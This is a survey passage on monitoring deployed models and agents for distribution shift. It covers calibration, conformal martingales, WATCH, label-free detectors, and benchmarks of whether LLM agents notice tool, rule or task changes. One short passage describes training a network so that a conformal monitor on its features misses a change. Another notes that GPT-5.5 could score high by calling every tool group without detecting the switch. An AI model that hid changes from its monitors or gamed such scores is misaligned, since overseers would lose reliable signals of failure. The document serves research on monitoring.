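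A regime change acts like that coin because it affects many steps at once. Suppose the price tool spends half its days on the old server and half on the weaker one, and a job needs ten successful calls without retries. Over many days, 80% confidence in each call is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the ten confidences gives an 11% chance of finishing the job, but the true average is 19%. More importantly, the chance is 35% on a good day and 3% on a bad one, and the confidence in each call doesn't show which kind of day it is.

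Lin and colleagues also measured calibration in real runs of up to 50 steps with four models. They calculated the ECE separately for each checkpoint, comparing the agent's confidence with whether the run eventually succeeded. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

Combining all the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. Suppose an agent always reports 70% confidence. If 80% of the runs measured at step 5 eventually succeed, but only 60% of those still going at step 40 do, the combined success rate can be 70%, which makes the agent look well calibrated. The runs that last to step 40 are also a different and often harder group. An agent can therefore become badly calibrated during a long task even if its tools and instructions stay the same.

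### Training a calibrator on whole runs

One response is to estimate confidence from the whole run. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features from the probabilities a model gave to its own words. The features include how those probabilities changed from step to step, how much they varied within a step, and how long the run was. They then trained a logistic regression on labelled runs to predict success from these features.

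They tested this on eight benchmarks. Two of them, SimpleQA (factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), show how much the benefit varies:

| Source of confidence | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | Humanity's Last Exam: ECE | Humanity's Last Exam: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Word probabilities in the last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
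| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Trained calibrator | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On the hard questions, the agents' stated confidence was off by 66 percentage points on average (the expected calibration error, or ECE), and the calibrator reduced this to 3. The AUROC, which is the chance that a successful run gets a higher score than a failed one, rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. So the calibrator corrected the overall level of confidence but was not much better at separating successful runs from failed ones. A calibrator that gave every run the average success rate would have an ECE near zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

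The 3-point figure is also less precise than it looks, because another language model judged the answers and disagreed with human experts on 5% to 10% of the ones the experts checked. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer agents may be more or less overconfident.

Some evidence suggests that the calibrator works on tasks it wasn't trained on. A version trained on several other datasets had the lowest ECE of the methods tested on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require planning and tools. Moving to a new benchmark is a distribution shift, but it differs from a tool or a goal changing partway through a run, which these benchmarks were not designed to test. If the price tool moved to a weaker server, the calibrator's estimates would still reflect runs from before the move. Zhang and colleagues trained it on as few as 100 labelled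 runs, so retraining might not take long, but someone would first have to notice that the old runs no longer applied.

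## Can a deployed model be monitored without constant false alarms?

One way to check whether old results still apply is to compare them with new ones in a significance test. A single test has a known false-alarm rate, but repeating it on live data makes a false alarm almost certain eventually.

Suppose an agent makes 100 calls a day to the price tool and raises an alarm on any day with 16 or more failures. At the normal 10% failure rate, about 4% of days reach that number by chance. The chance of at least one false alarm in *n* days is therefore 1 − 0.96ⁿ, which is 71% after a month and 98% after 100 days.

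Testing the whole record every day, instead of only the latest day, makes the chance of a false alarm grow more slowly but doesn't stop it growing. With an ordinary 5% test, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten tests and 37% after a hundred, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

### Betting that something has changed

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced a remedy in 2003, the *conformal test martingale*. It turns each new result into a *conformal p-value*, which is the result's rank among the earlier ones. If *v* is a score for how strange the new result is, such as a response time, and there are *n* earlier scores, then

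*p* = (number of scores above *v* + *u* × number equal to *v*) / (*n* + 1)

The counts include the new score itself, and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 2 of 99 earlier responses were slower than the latest one, *p* is between 0.02 and 0.03.

The method assumes that, while nothing changes, the results are *exchangeable*, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. The new result is then equally likely to have any rank. If each result is added to the record for later comparisons, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of response times.

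As in Ram and Ramdas's detector, a bettor's winnings measure the evidence of a change. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the p-values will not be spread evenly. A simple bet on small p-values multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − *p* each time. The average multiplier is exactly 1 if nothing has changed, so the game is fair. Wealth in a fair game is called a *martingale*, and Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if it starts at 1 and can't become negative,

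P(wealth ever reaches *c*) ≤ 1/*c*

If the chance of ever reaching 100 were above 1%, a bettor who stopped there would leave with more than the starting stake of 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So a monitor that raises an alarm when wealth reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs. This guarantee is stronger than a limit on the average run length, which allows a false alarm eventually.

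For the price tool, the score is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. With a long record at the 10% failure rate, a failure gives a p-value between 0 and 0.1, and a success gives one between 0.1 and 1. Once the failure rate rises to 30%, the wealth typically grows by about 5% per call and takes about 97 calls to go from 1 to 100. A bettor who knew both failure rates could choose better stakes and reach 100 in about 30 calls.

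A single outlier has little effect, because no result can multiply the wealth by more than 1.5. It would take 12 of the most extreme results in a row to raise the wealth from 1 to 100. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) similarly treats a sustained run of small p-values as the sign of a structural change.

### Separating benign shifts from harmful ones

A standard conformal martingale can raise an alarm for any change, even a harmless one. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, the model should still work, because its training data included many of them and their risk is easy to predict. But it may fail if the patients become much older than any in the training data, or if a new microbe is unusually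 severe in children.

The first two cases are *covariate shifts*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome does not. The new microbe causes a *concept shift*, a change in that relation. The price tool's move to a weaker server is also a concept shift, since the same requests now fail more often.

WATCH allows for a new mix of inputs by weighting the earlier scores when it calculates the p-value. Each weight is proportional to how much more common that kind of input has become. If people under 40 made up 30% of the old patients and make up 60% of the new ones, each of their scores counts double, and everyone else's counts 4/7 as much. WATCH estimates the weights with a classifier trained to tell new inputs from old ones. The bettor then bets against the narrower claim that the relation between input and outcome is unchanged and the weights correctly describe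 the new mix.

A second martingale looks only at the inputs, using each one's distance from its nearest neighbour as the score. When this martingale crosses a threshold, WATCH starts to reweight. The two martingales together suggest a diagnosis:

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No sign of change |
| High | Low | Benign change in the inputs |
| High | High | Inputs have changed too much to adapt |
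| Low | High | Relation between input and outcome has changed |

The third diagnosis can be wrong, because a new mix of patients and a new microbe arriving together would give the same pattern.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on models that predict a range of values meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The share of ranges that contain the right answer is called *coverage*. In one test with medical spending data, the mix of people changed after 500 of 3,000 cases, which pushed the unadjusted model's coverage above 90%. Averaged over 200 runs, the standard martingale still crossed its alarm threshold. WATCH stayed below it and made the ranges narrower, and so more informative.

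A second test used photographs with altered brightness. With mild changes to fewer than half of the photographs, the standard martingale quickly raised an alarm and WATCH did not. WATCH raised an alarm when 70% of the photographs had the most severe changes. These results are averages of only five runs.

For concept shifts, the aim was to raise an alarm quickly. The main baseline was a test by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas that tracks how often the predicted ranges miss the right answer. All the methods had a 1% limit on ever raising a false alarm. The average delays, in cases, were:

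| Data | WATCH | Standard martingale | Podkopaev-Ramdas test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH was at least three times faster than the baseline and about as fast as the standard martingale, so the ability to adapt barely slowed it here. Part of its advantage over the baseline probably comes from using the size of each error, which carries more information than whether the predicted range missed the true value.

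WATCH's advantage shrank when the methods only had to keep the average run length at 20,000 cases. Its delays were then 102, 156 and 143, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for the fastest version of the baseline. But WATCH needed far less computation, taking about 0.7 seconds on the medical data while the baseline took 82.

The false-alarm guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. The first four versions of the paper omitted a necessary condition from the main theorem. Prinster and colleagues added it in the fifth version, after Claude Opus 5 helped them find the gap. The condition holds for the covariate shifts they study. But once the program starts to reweight, it compares every new case with the same fixed record, so the p-values are no longer independent. The proof then holds only if each case gets a fresh record or the fixed record is large enough to represent the old distribution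 exactly.

WATCH's definition of harm is also broader than most users would choose. It includes ranges that contain the right answer more often than intended, because they are wider than necessary. In one simulation, a simple classifier couldn't learn the new mix of inputs, and WATCH raised an alarm even though coverage had gone up.

### Widening the predictions instead

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the predictions instead of raising an alarm. Their method keeps a working error level *α*ₜ, which starts at the target *α*, and predicts a set of answers that would have missed a share *α*ₜ of recent cases. After each outcome, it updates the level:

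*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10% and *γ* = 0.005, the value they use, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and widens the next set, while a hit raises the level by 0.0005 and narrows the next set. These adjustments balance when one set in ten misses. A large step size *γ*, like a high learning rate, adapts quickly to a real change but also reacts to noise.

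Gibbs and Candès prove that, whatever produces the data, the share of misses over *T* steps differs from the target by at most

(max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*) / (*Tγ*)

With the settings above, this is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction, because coverage is correct only on average over the stream.

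In a test on the volatility of 12 stocks, the adaptive method kept two-year coverage near 90% for all of them. A version with a fixed error level failed clearly on several, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

Good coverage doesn't show whether noise or a lasting change caused the misses. If the price tool's response times become more erratic, the range should widen. If every response takes five seconds longer, the model should raise its forecast by five seconds and keep the range narrow. Adaptive conformal inference widens the range in both cases, unless someone also retrains the forecasting model.

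With the same settings, 23 misses in a row push the level below zero, and the next set is useless because it contains every possible answer. That set can't miss, so the method can meet its coverage target even with a model that no longer predicts anything. A falling *α*ₜ shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause.

### Long quiet periods and gradual change

Most deployed models work normally for a long time before anything changes, and the longer they do, the slower conformal martingales are to detect the change. This is partly because the bettor typically loses wealth while the model works normally. With the simple bet against the price tool, the wealth typically shrinks by about 4% per normal call, even though the game is fair on average. After 1,000 normal calls, the bettor would need about 1,050 calls at the 30% failure rate to reach a wealth of 100, instead of 97 with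 no normal calls beforehand. WATCH reduces this loss by spreading the wealth over several bets, including not betting at all. Its delays in the table above came after only 100 normal cases, so they may be longer in a system that has run for months.

The other cause is that the record used for comparison keeps growing. After a change, new results are added to it, and similar results soon look normal. If the change comes after 100 calls, then 100 calls later half of the record is from after the change. The problem is even greater with gradual change, because slightly worse results enter the record before they look unusual.

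*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) addresses both problems. Its method compares every result with a fixed record and charges a fee on each bet to allow for errors in that record. It also divides the initial wealth among many bettors, each of whom holds cash until a different starting step, so the bettor who starts just after the change has lost nothing. If the change comes after 1,000 calls, that bettor gets only about 1/69,000 of the initial wealth. Even so, the bettor would need only about 330 calls to bring the total to 100 by making the same simple bet on the price tool without a fee.

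In a test with 1,000 reference images, the monitor tracked how uncertain an image classifier was about each new photograph. After 8,000 clean photographs, the monitor typically detected heavy corruption within 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier fixed-record method. It was also faster in simulations of steady drift, although the guarantee on its detection delay applies only to a change to a single new, fixed distribution.

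Liu and colleagues prove that limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm unavoidably slows detection. For any such monitor, the delay grows at least with the logarithm of the time before the change, even if the distributions before and after the change are known. Huang and Veeravalli found the same kind of growth for a fixed monitoring period.

### When ordinary noise comes in bursts

Results may not be exchangeable even if they are noisy in the same way every day. If the price tool's failures come in bursts, some sequences of successes and failures are much more probable than their reorderings, so Ville's bound no longer applies.

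Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, show that a monitor's false-alarm guarantee can fail badly when forecasts overlap. They studied models that, at every step, forecast the next 96 steps of a series such as electricity use. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so their errors are strongly related. In simulations where nothing changed, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm limit raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when forecasts shared no outcomes, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when they overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in the simulation.

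On real data, the monitor raised an alarm in all 180 runs. Each run supplied 96 records, each made by taking every 96th score from a different starting point. Spacing out the scores this way reduced the share of records with an alarm from about 65% to 4%. Removing the overlap between scores does not ensure that a false-alarm limit holds, because real series have other patterns, such as weekly cycles. It also means waiting longer for each piece of evidence.

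### When the right answers come late or never

The price tool's successes and failures are known at once, but it can take two weeks to check a model's prediction of whether a patient will die within 14 days. Some monitors are therefore designed to detect harm from the inputs alone.

One approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses the second model only to separate large errors from small ones, which it may do well even if it estimates their size poorly. But without correct answers to check against, nobody can confirm that it still separates them well after a change.

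Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement instead. They train a network whose last layer represents a range of plausible versions of the model, then

1. draw many sets of predictions from those versions and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main model;
2. repeat this on many samples of ordinary data to find the normal range of that rate;
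3. raise an alarm if new inputs give a rate above, say, 95% of the normal ones.

Only harmful changes in the inputs should raise the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this works under certain assumptions about the shift. In tests on data including hospital records, they report few false alarms under harmless shifts and detection rates competitive with other methods. But a 5% false-alarm rate applies to each check, so daily checks bring back the problem of repeated testing.

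Neither approach can detect a pure concept shift, such as the price tool's server move, because the inputs stay the same. But comparing the model's outputs with even a few correct answers may be enough to reveal one.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines a few correct answers with many guesses from another AI model. The method first estimates the monitored model's error rate as if the guesses were correct. It then uses the cases with known answers to measure how far the guesses distort that estimate, and subtracts the distortion. It raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the average error since deployment has risen by more than a chosen amount.

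The test used one correct answer and 15 guesses per step. An image classifier's error passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760 with the guesses included and step 800 with the correct answers alone. A monitor with no correct answers raised no alarm during the test. For a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the guesses and step 530 without them. The guesses shortened the delay by only 12% to 20%, although better guessing models helped more. The permitted chance of a false alarm was also high, at 25%.

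Averaging over all calls since deployment makes late changes hard to see. If the price tool fails 10% of the time for 1,000 calls and then 30%, the average takes about 333 more calls to rise by five percentage points. Until then, the average stays within a five-point limit, even though the tool fails three times as often as before.

Free text is even harder to monitor because there may be no single right answer. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a betting method that learns from the text which way it is changing. On three datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, it detected shifts faster than monitors with a fixed measure of change. As few as 30 reference examples were enough to control the average run length. Someone still has to judge whether a detected change is harmful.

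### Models that adapt to the change

Some models keep learning after deployment, which can hide a change from a monitor that tracks their errors. Han and colleagues added a lasting change to their forecasting data and ran the same detector on the errors of the original, frozen model and on those of the adapting model. Within 960 steps, the detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs with the frozen model's errors and in none with the adapting model's. It raised no alarms in 45 matching runs without the change.

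The adapting model also did worse overall than the frozen one in 29 of 30 comparisons when feedback arrived as it would in practice. Keeping a frozen copy running gives a clearer signal of change and a way to check whether adapting helps. The evidence comes from one adaptation method, and another method improved most of the forecasts.

A model can also learn during training to ignore a change. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, trains a network to do its task while keeping a conformal martingale on its internal features low. In one simulation, a robot's training examples come from tables of slightly different colours, and the network learns features that hide the colour. This helps the robot work with tables of very different colours, but a monitor using those features would probably miss a change of colour, even if colour later mattered to the task. A monitor on the raw inputs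 could still detect it.

### Many monitors at once

An organisation may monitor hundreds of tools and models. If it runs 100 independent monitors, each with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one does is up to 63%. Raising every threshold from 100 to 10,000 lowers that chance to at most 1%. With the simple bet on the price tool, this doubles the detection delay from about 97 calls to about 194.

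The organisation could instead average the wealth of all 100 bettors and raise an alarm when the average reaches 100. The average is still a fair game even if the tools' results are related, as long as each bet is fair given all the data the monitors have collected so far. If only one tool changes, its bettor's wealth must still reach about 10,000. If a shared server slows all 100 tools, each bettor's wealth only has to reach 100, so the alarm takes about half as long.

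The false-alarm bound for the group holds only if the bound for each monitor does. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) raises an alarm when any of several martingales crosses a threshold, but it reuses one fixed record without proving that the bets stay fair. It therefore calls its false-alarm limits nominal and checks them by experiment. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) offers a fix without a fee on the bets. It calculates the exact probability of each rank, given the earlier ranks against the same record, and sets the odds to match.

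## Do language-model agents notice when things change?

A language-model agent usually has to infer a change from the text it is given, without a running CUSUM score or martingale to help detect it. Researchers have tested how well models do this with streams of numbers, games of chance, unreliable tools and simulated office work.

### A stream of numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, predict numbers between 0 and 999. The first 1,000 numbers came from a bell curve centred on 300 with a standard deviation of 100, and the rest came from one with the same spread centred on 700. The model gives a probability to every possible next number, so the researchers could calculate the mean and spread it expected directly from those probabilities.

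After the switch, the predicted mean moved quickly to 700. The predicted spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to its true value. Widening the spread is sensible after a surprise, because any narrow forecast is less reliable for a while.

The model adapted much faster than the "ideal observer" that Sarfati and colleagues compared it with. But that observer is ideal only for a stream that never changes. It assumes that the numbers all come from the same bell curve, so it averages the old numbers with the new ones. After 300 new numbers, its predicted mean is still only about 392 and its predicted spread is nearly twice the true one.

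A fairer standard is a learner that allows for jumps, such as the run-length recursion. If it is set to expect a jump about once in 1,000 numbers and is given the spread, a first number of 700 raises the probability it assigns to a change to about 43%, and a second 700 makes a change nearly certain. Even if it then had to learn the spread from scratch, its estimate would be within about 5% of the right value after 30 numbers. The model's spread settled slowly by comparison, because 300 tokens contain at least 150 numbers. The model may simply be slow to learn distributions, since it also needed about 100 numbers to match the first one.

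When Sarfati and colleagues switched the stream back and forth in blocks of 1,000 numbers, the model responded faster to later switches. It may have learned to expect switches, or it may have recognised a distribution it had already seen. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the stream always returned to one of the same two distributions. The jump was four times the standard deviation of the noise, so the change was easy to detect.

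### Games of chance

A model that predicts a stream well can still choose badly. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model chose repeatedly between two planets that might hold gold. In one version, each planet yielded gold 25% of the time. With the least random settings, in at least 90% of its runs, each model chose the same planet at least 80% of the time. After finding nothing, the DeepSeek and Gemini models switched planets only about 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 9%.

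Sticking with one planet didn't reduce the reward, because the planets were equally good and the odds never changed. If the odds did change, a model that hardly ever visited the other planet would miss an improvement there. Fitting a learning model to the choices gave low learning rates, between 0.09 and 0.33. The estimate of choice consistency was nearly always at the highest value the fit allowed, which makes the learning rates less certain too.

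In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on people's choices in 160 experiments, on a choice between two options. One option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials their odds swapped. A learner who knew those odds and expected a swap about once in 100 trials would favour the other option after three losses in a row.

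Centaur predicted the next choice in a record of successful reversals better than the ordinary Llama model did. But when it had to make its own choices, it reversed only weakly on average. In some of the 32 runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The ordinary Llama model reversed more clearly. A model can predict choices well without being able to adapt, because most choices repeat the previous one, and a rule that always predicts a repeat is right on nearly every trial except the switch.

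### A tool group that quietly stops working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) describes the closest test to the price-tool example. Agents did scheduling tasks with three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which was reliable at a time. Group A was reliable for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Each run then split into three versions, in which B stayed reliable, A became reliable again, or C became reliable for the first time. The tools' names and descriptions stayed the same, so an agent could learn of a switch only from the results it got.

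Here is the share of turns in which each agent used a reliable tool and completed the task after the split, averaged over 16 runs:

| Model | B still works | Back to A | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Every model did worst when it had to start using a group that had never worked before. Comparison with the version without a switch shows that the extra failures came from the change and not from the length of the run.

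GPT-5.5 could have earned its high score without noticing the switch. A turn counted as complete if any call reached a reliable tool, so an agent that always called every group would never need to detect a change, though it would make extra calls. Even when nothing had changed, GPT-5.5 usually called a second group as well as the reliable one, so only about half of its calls went to the reliable group. After the switch to C, it called all three groups in about half of its turns.

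Ye also tried instructing the models to reuse the last tool that worked and to switch groups after a failure. The score for this experiment is the product of the reliable group's shares of calls after each split or shift. With this instruction, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it hardly changed for the two weaker models.

Switching after one failure works well if a failure nearly always means that the tool has stopped working, but it works badly if the tool sometimes fails by chance. Suppose an agent can choose between the price tool at its old 10% failure rate and another tool that fails 30% of the time. If it switches after every failure, it will make a quarter of its calls to the worse tool and fail 15% of the time overall, instead of 10%. Ye's experiments varied which group was reliable but not how often a reliable tool failed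 by chance, so they couldn't reveal this problem.

### Hidden rules that drift

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can learn how an environment works and then notice that what it learned is out of date, whereas Ye's test only requires the agent to find the tools that work. The benchmark has 256 episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each episode, the agent sees cases described by several numbers and picks one of four actions, from the mildest intervention to the strongest. For example, a security agent might have to decide how firmly to respond to an alert.

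A hidden rule decides which action is best. It may add up the relevant factors, require all of them to pass a threshold, require any one of them to, or check them in order of priority. The agent knows these four types but not which one applies or which factors matter. An episode then goes as follows:

1. The agent can invent cases of its own and see how well each of the four actions would do. It decides how many to try, if any.
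2. It receives a small batch of real cases, chooses an action for each, and learns how well its choices did.
3. It repeats these two steps with further batches.
4. At some point, without warning, one relevant factor stops mattering and another takes its place, while a third starts to push in the opposite direction.

*Calibrated accuracy* gives partial credit for nearly optimal choices and is scaled so that random choices score 0% and perfect ones 100%. *Change recognition* compares the agent's description of the rule just before the drift with its description at the end. The score rises when the agent reports real changes and falls when it reports changes that did not happen.

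| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Different cases tried | Old cases tried again after the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | 88 | 10.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 99 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 113 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 42 | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 23 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 10.3% | 13 | 0.1 |
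| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 13.8% | 8 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 6.3% | 5 | 0.2 |

Six of the eight models had learned enough before the drift for their accuracy to have room to fall. It dropped by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the drift. By the last two batches, all six had partly recovered but were still 7 to 19 points below their pre-drift accuracy.

Many agents gave no sign of noticing the drift. In 36% of the episodes where comparison was possible, the agent described the rule identically before and after it. For GPT-6 Luna, this happened in 66%. On average, 46% of the changes that models reported were real, and models reported only 26% of the real changes. They were better at recognizing that a new factor mattered than that a familiar one had reversed. They fully identified the replacement but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, while the opposite happened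 in only 4.1%.

The rules have no random element, so if an agent repeats an old case and gets a different answer, the rule must have changed. Most models seldom repeated old cases, as the table shows. The stronger models, as well as Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Luna, recognised changes better in episodes where they repeated more cases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated the most cases but recognised fewer changes than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the models also differ in how well they use the results.

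Three variations help show why the task is difficult. When nothing drifted, accuracy rose by an average of 6.2 points, and by 14.7 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GPT-6 Sol barely improved, so most of its shortfall came from not fully learning the rules in the first place. When past cases and choices stayed visible to the agent, accuracy rose by 9.4 points. When agents had to try a minimum number of cases before each batch, they tried an average of 54 instead of 34, but accuracy fell by 2 points.

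Wang, Lai and colleagues conclude that agents learn well from good evidence but are poor at collecting it. The standard version may overstate how badly a deployed agent would do, because it removes completed cases from the agent's history, whereas most agents can see their own past work. But Qwen3.8-27B did worse with the extra history, perhaps because it tried fewer new cases and relied on old ones that the drift had made misleading.

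### Breaking one assumption

A hidden rule about four actions is a long way from ordinary computer work. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Such an agent relies on many things that its instructions don't mention, such as being able to save files in a certain folder. The researchers' system, AGNI, finds one of these assumptions and breaks it:

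1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task several times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 then examines the attempts and lists what they assumed about the computer.
3. It proposes changes that would make an assumption false, for instance making the folder read-only, and builds a modified version of the computer along with a new solution.
4. AGNI keeps the modified task only if the new solution works, the original solution fails, and GPT-5.5 can solve it at least once without being told about the change.
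5. It also checks that the successful attempts ran into the change and dealt with it honestly.

The instructions and the test for success stay the same, so the agent has the same job to do in both versions. Singh and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task. The three task sets were Endless Terminals (140 pairs of tasks), TB-Lite (118 pairs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs). Average success fell by 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points, respectively. These are the success rates on the first and last sets:

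| Model | Endless Terminals: original | Modified | Terminal-Bench 2: original | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 75.9% | 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 16.6% |
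| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 21.1% | 6.9% |

Performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks but scored 12 points lower than it on the modified ones. How far scores dropped depends partly on how AGNI selects tasks, because it keeps only changes that make a known solution fail. The selection probably also favours GPT-5.5, because that model had to be able to solve every modified task.

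Some of the loss might come from the modified tasks being harder. To check, the researchers told the agents exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it. On Endless Terminals, this recovered 72% of the lost success on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. So most of the difficulty was in working out what had changed, and the rest was in dealing with it.

Failing to see any sign of the change explains little of the difference between models. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, read through the runs and marked how far each agent got:

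| | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was different | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Worked out what it was | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models recognised the problem equally often, but Grok-4.20 often failed to then identify a cause and make a new plan. Models that adapted badly gave up sooner and were more likely to retry an approach that had already failed, as if the fault were temporary. More reasoning helped some models a lot, raising GPT-5.4-mini's success on modified tasks from 42% to 62%, but Kimi-2.6 did better with a medium amount than with a large one.

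Training can help too. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 tasks with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, varying the kind of tasks. The results on Endless Terminals tasks that it hadn't trained on were:

| Training | Original tasks | Modified tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Ordinary tasks and modified versions of different ones | 56.2% | 27.6% |
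| Ordinary tasks and modified versions of the same ones | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same pairs, with the agent labelling the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

The labels in the last row were "execute", "inspect", "diagnose", "revise" and "verify". Extra rewards for using them in sensible patterns added at most about one point, and one such scheme lowered success on modified tasks to 25.1%. General skill may account for part of the improvement from training. Another training method, ECHO, reached 26.3% on modified tasks after training only on ordinary tasks, nearly as high as GRPO after training on modified versions of different tasks.

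The folder in AGNI's example is read-only from the moment the agent starts work. The agent never sees the old environment during the run, so its record contains no change-point. The agent instead has to overcome an expectation from its training about how computers usually behave. This makes AGNI a good test of whether an agent can abandon a wrong assumption, but a weaker test of whether it would notice a tool getting worse halfway through a job.

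### A company heading into a downturn

Some changes produce no error message. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026), eleven models each managed the finances of a simulated lending company for up to 132 months. Every month, the agent could try to raise money, bring the accounts up to date, or do nothing. The run ended if the company ran out of cash. The company's results varied randomly from month to month, while the wider economy followed a fixed path taken from history that included a recession.

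Most failures came between months 40 and 60, as conditions turned from good to bad. Han, Qian and colleagues report that 16% of runs survived to the end, although their figures for individual models average 19%. Two experienced finance professionals both survived. They had raised a lot of money in the first 20 months, so they had a large reserve when the downturn came.

Many agents checked too little to notice a change. GPT-5.4 examined the company's position at the start, never revisited the analysis, and did nothing in 99% of months. Qwen3.5-397B made many forecasts but never updated the accounts, so it was working from old information. Even quick detection might not have saved them, because new funding took one to six months to arrive and was harder to raise in bad conditions. The simulation is therefore a better test of preparation than of the ability to tell a downturn from a few bad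 months.

### When the user changes the task

A user can change the task while every tool keeps working as before. In most tests of this, the agent is told about the change directly. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), voice agents handled several jobs at once while the user changed the order of priority, cancelled a job or added one. When nothing changed, the five agents reported all the required results in 80% of cases on average. That fell to 68% when the priorities changed, 74% when the user cancelled a job and 59% when the user added one.

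The agents usually followed the new request, but often omitted the result of an earlier one. All five reported the added job's result in at least 75% of cases, but they reported every result in only 50% to 75%. After the user cancelled a job, GPT Live suppressed the unwanted result only 40% of the time.

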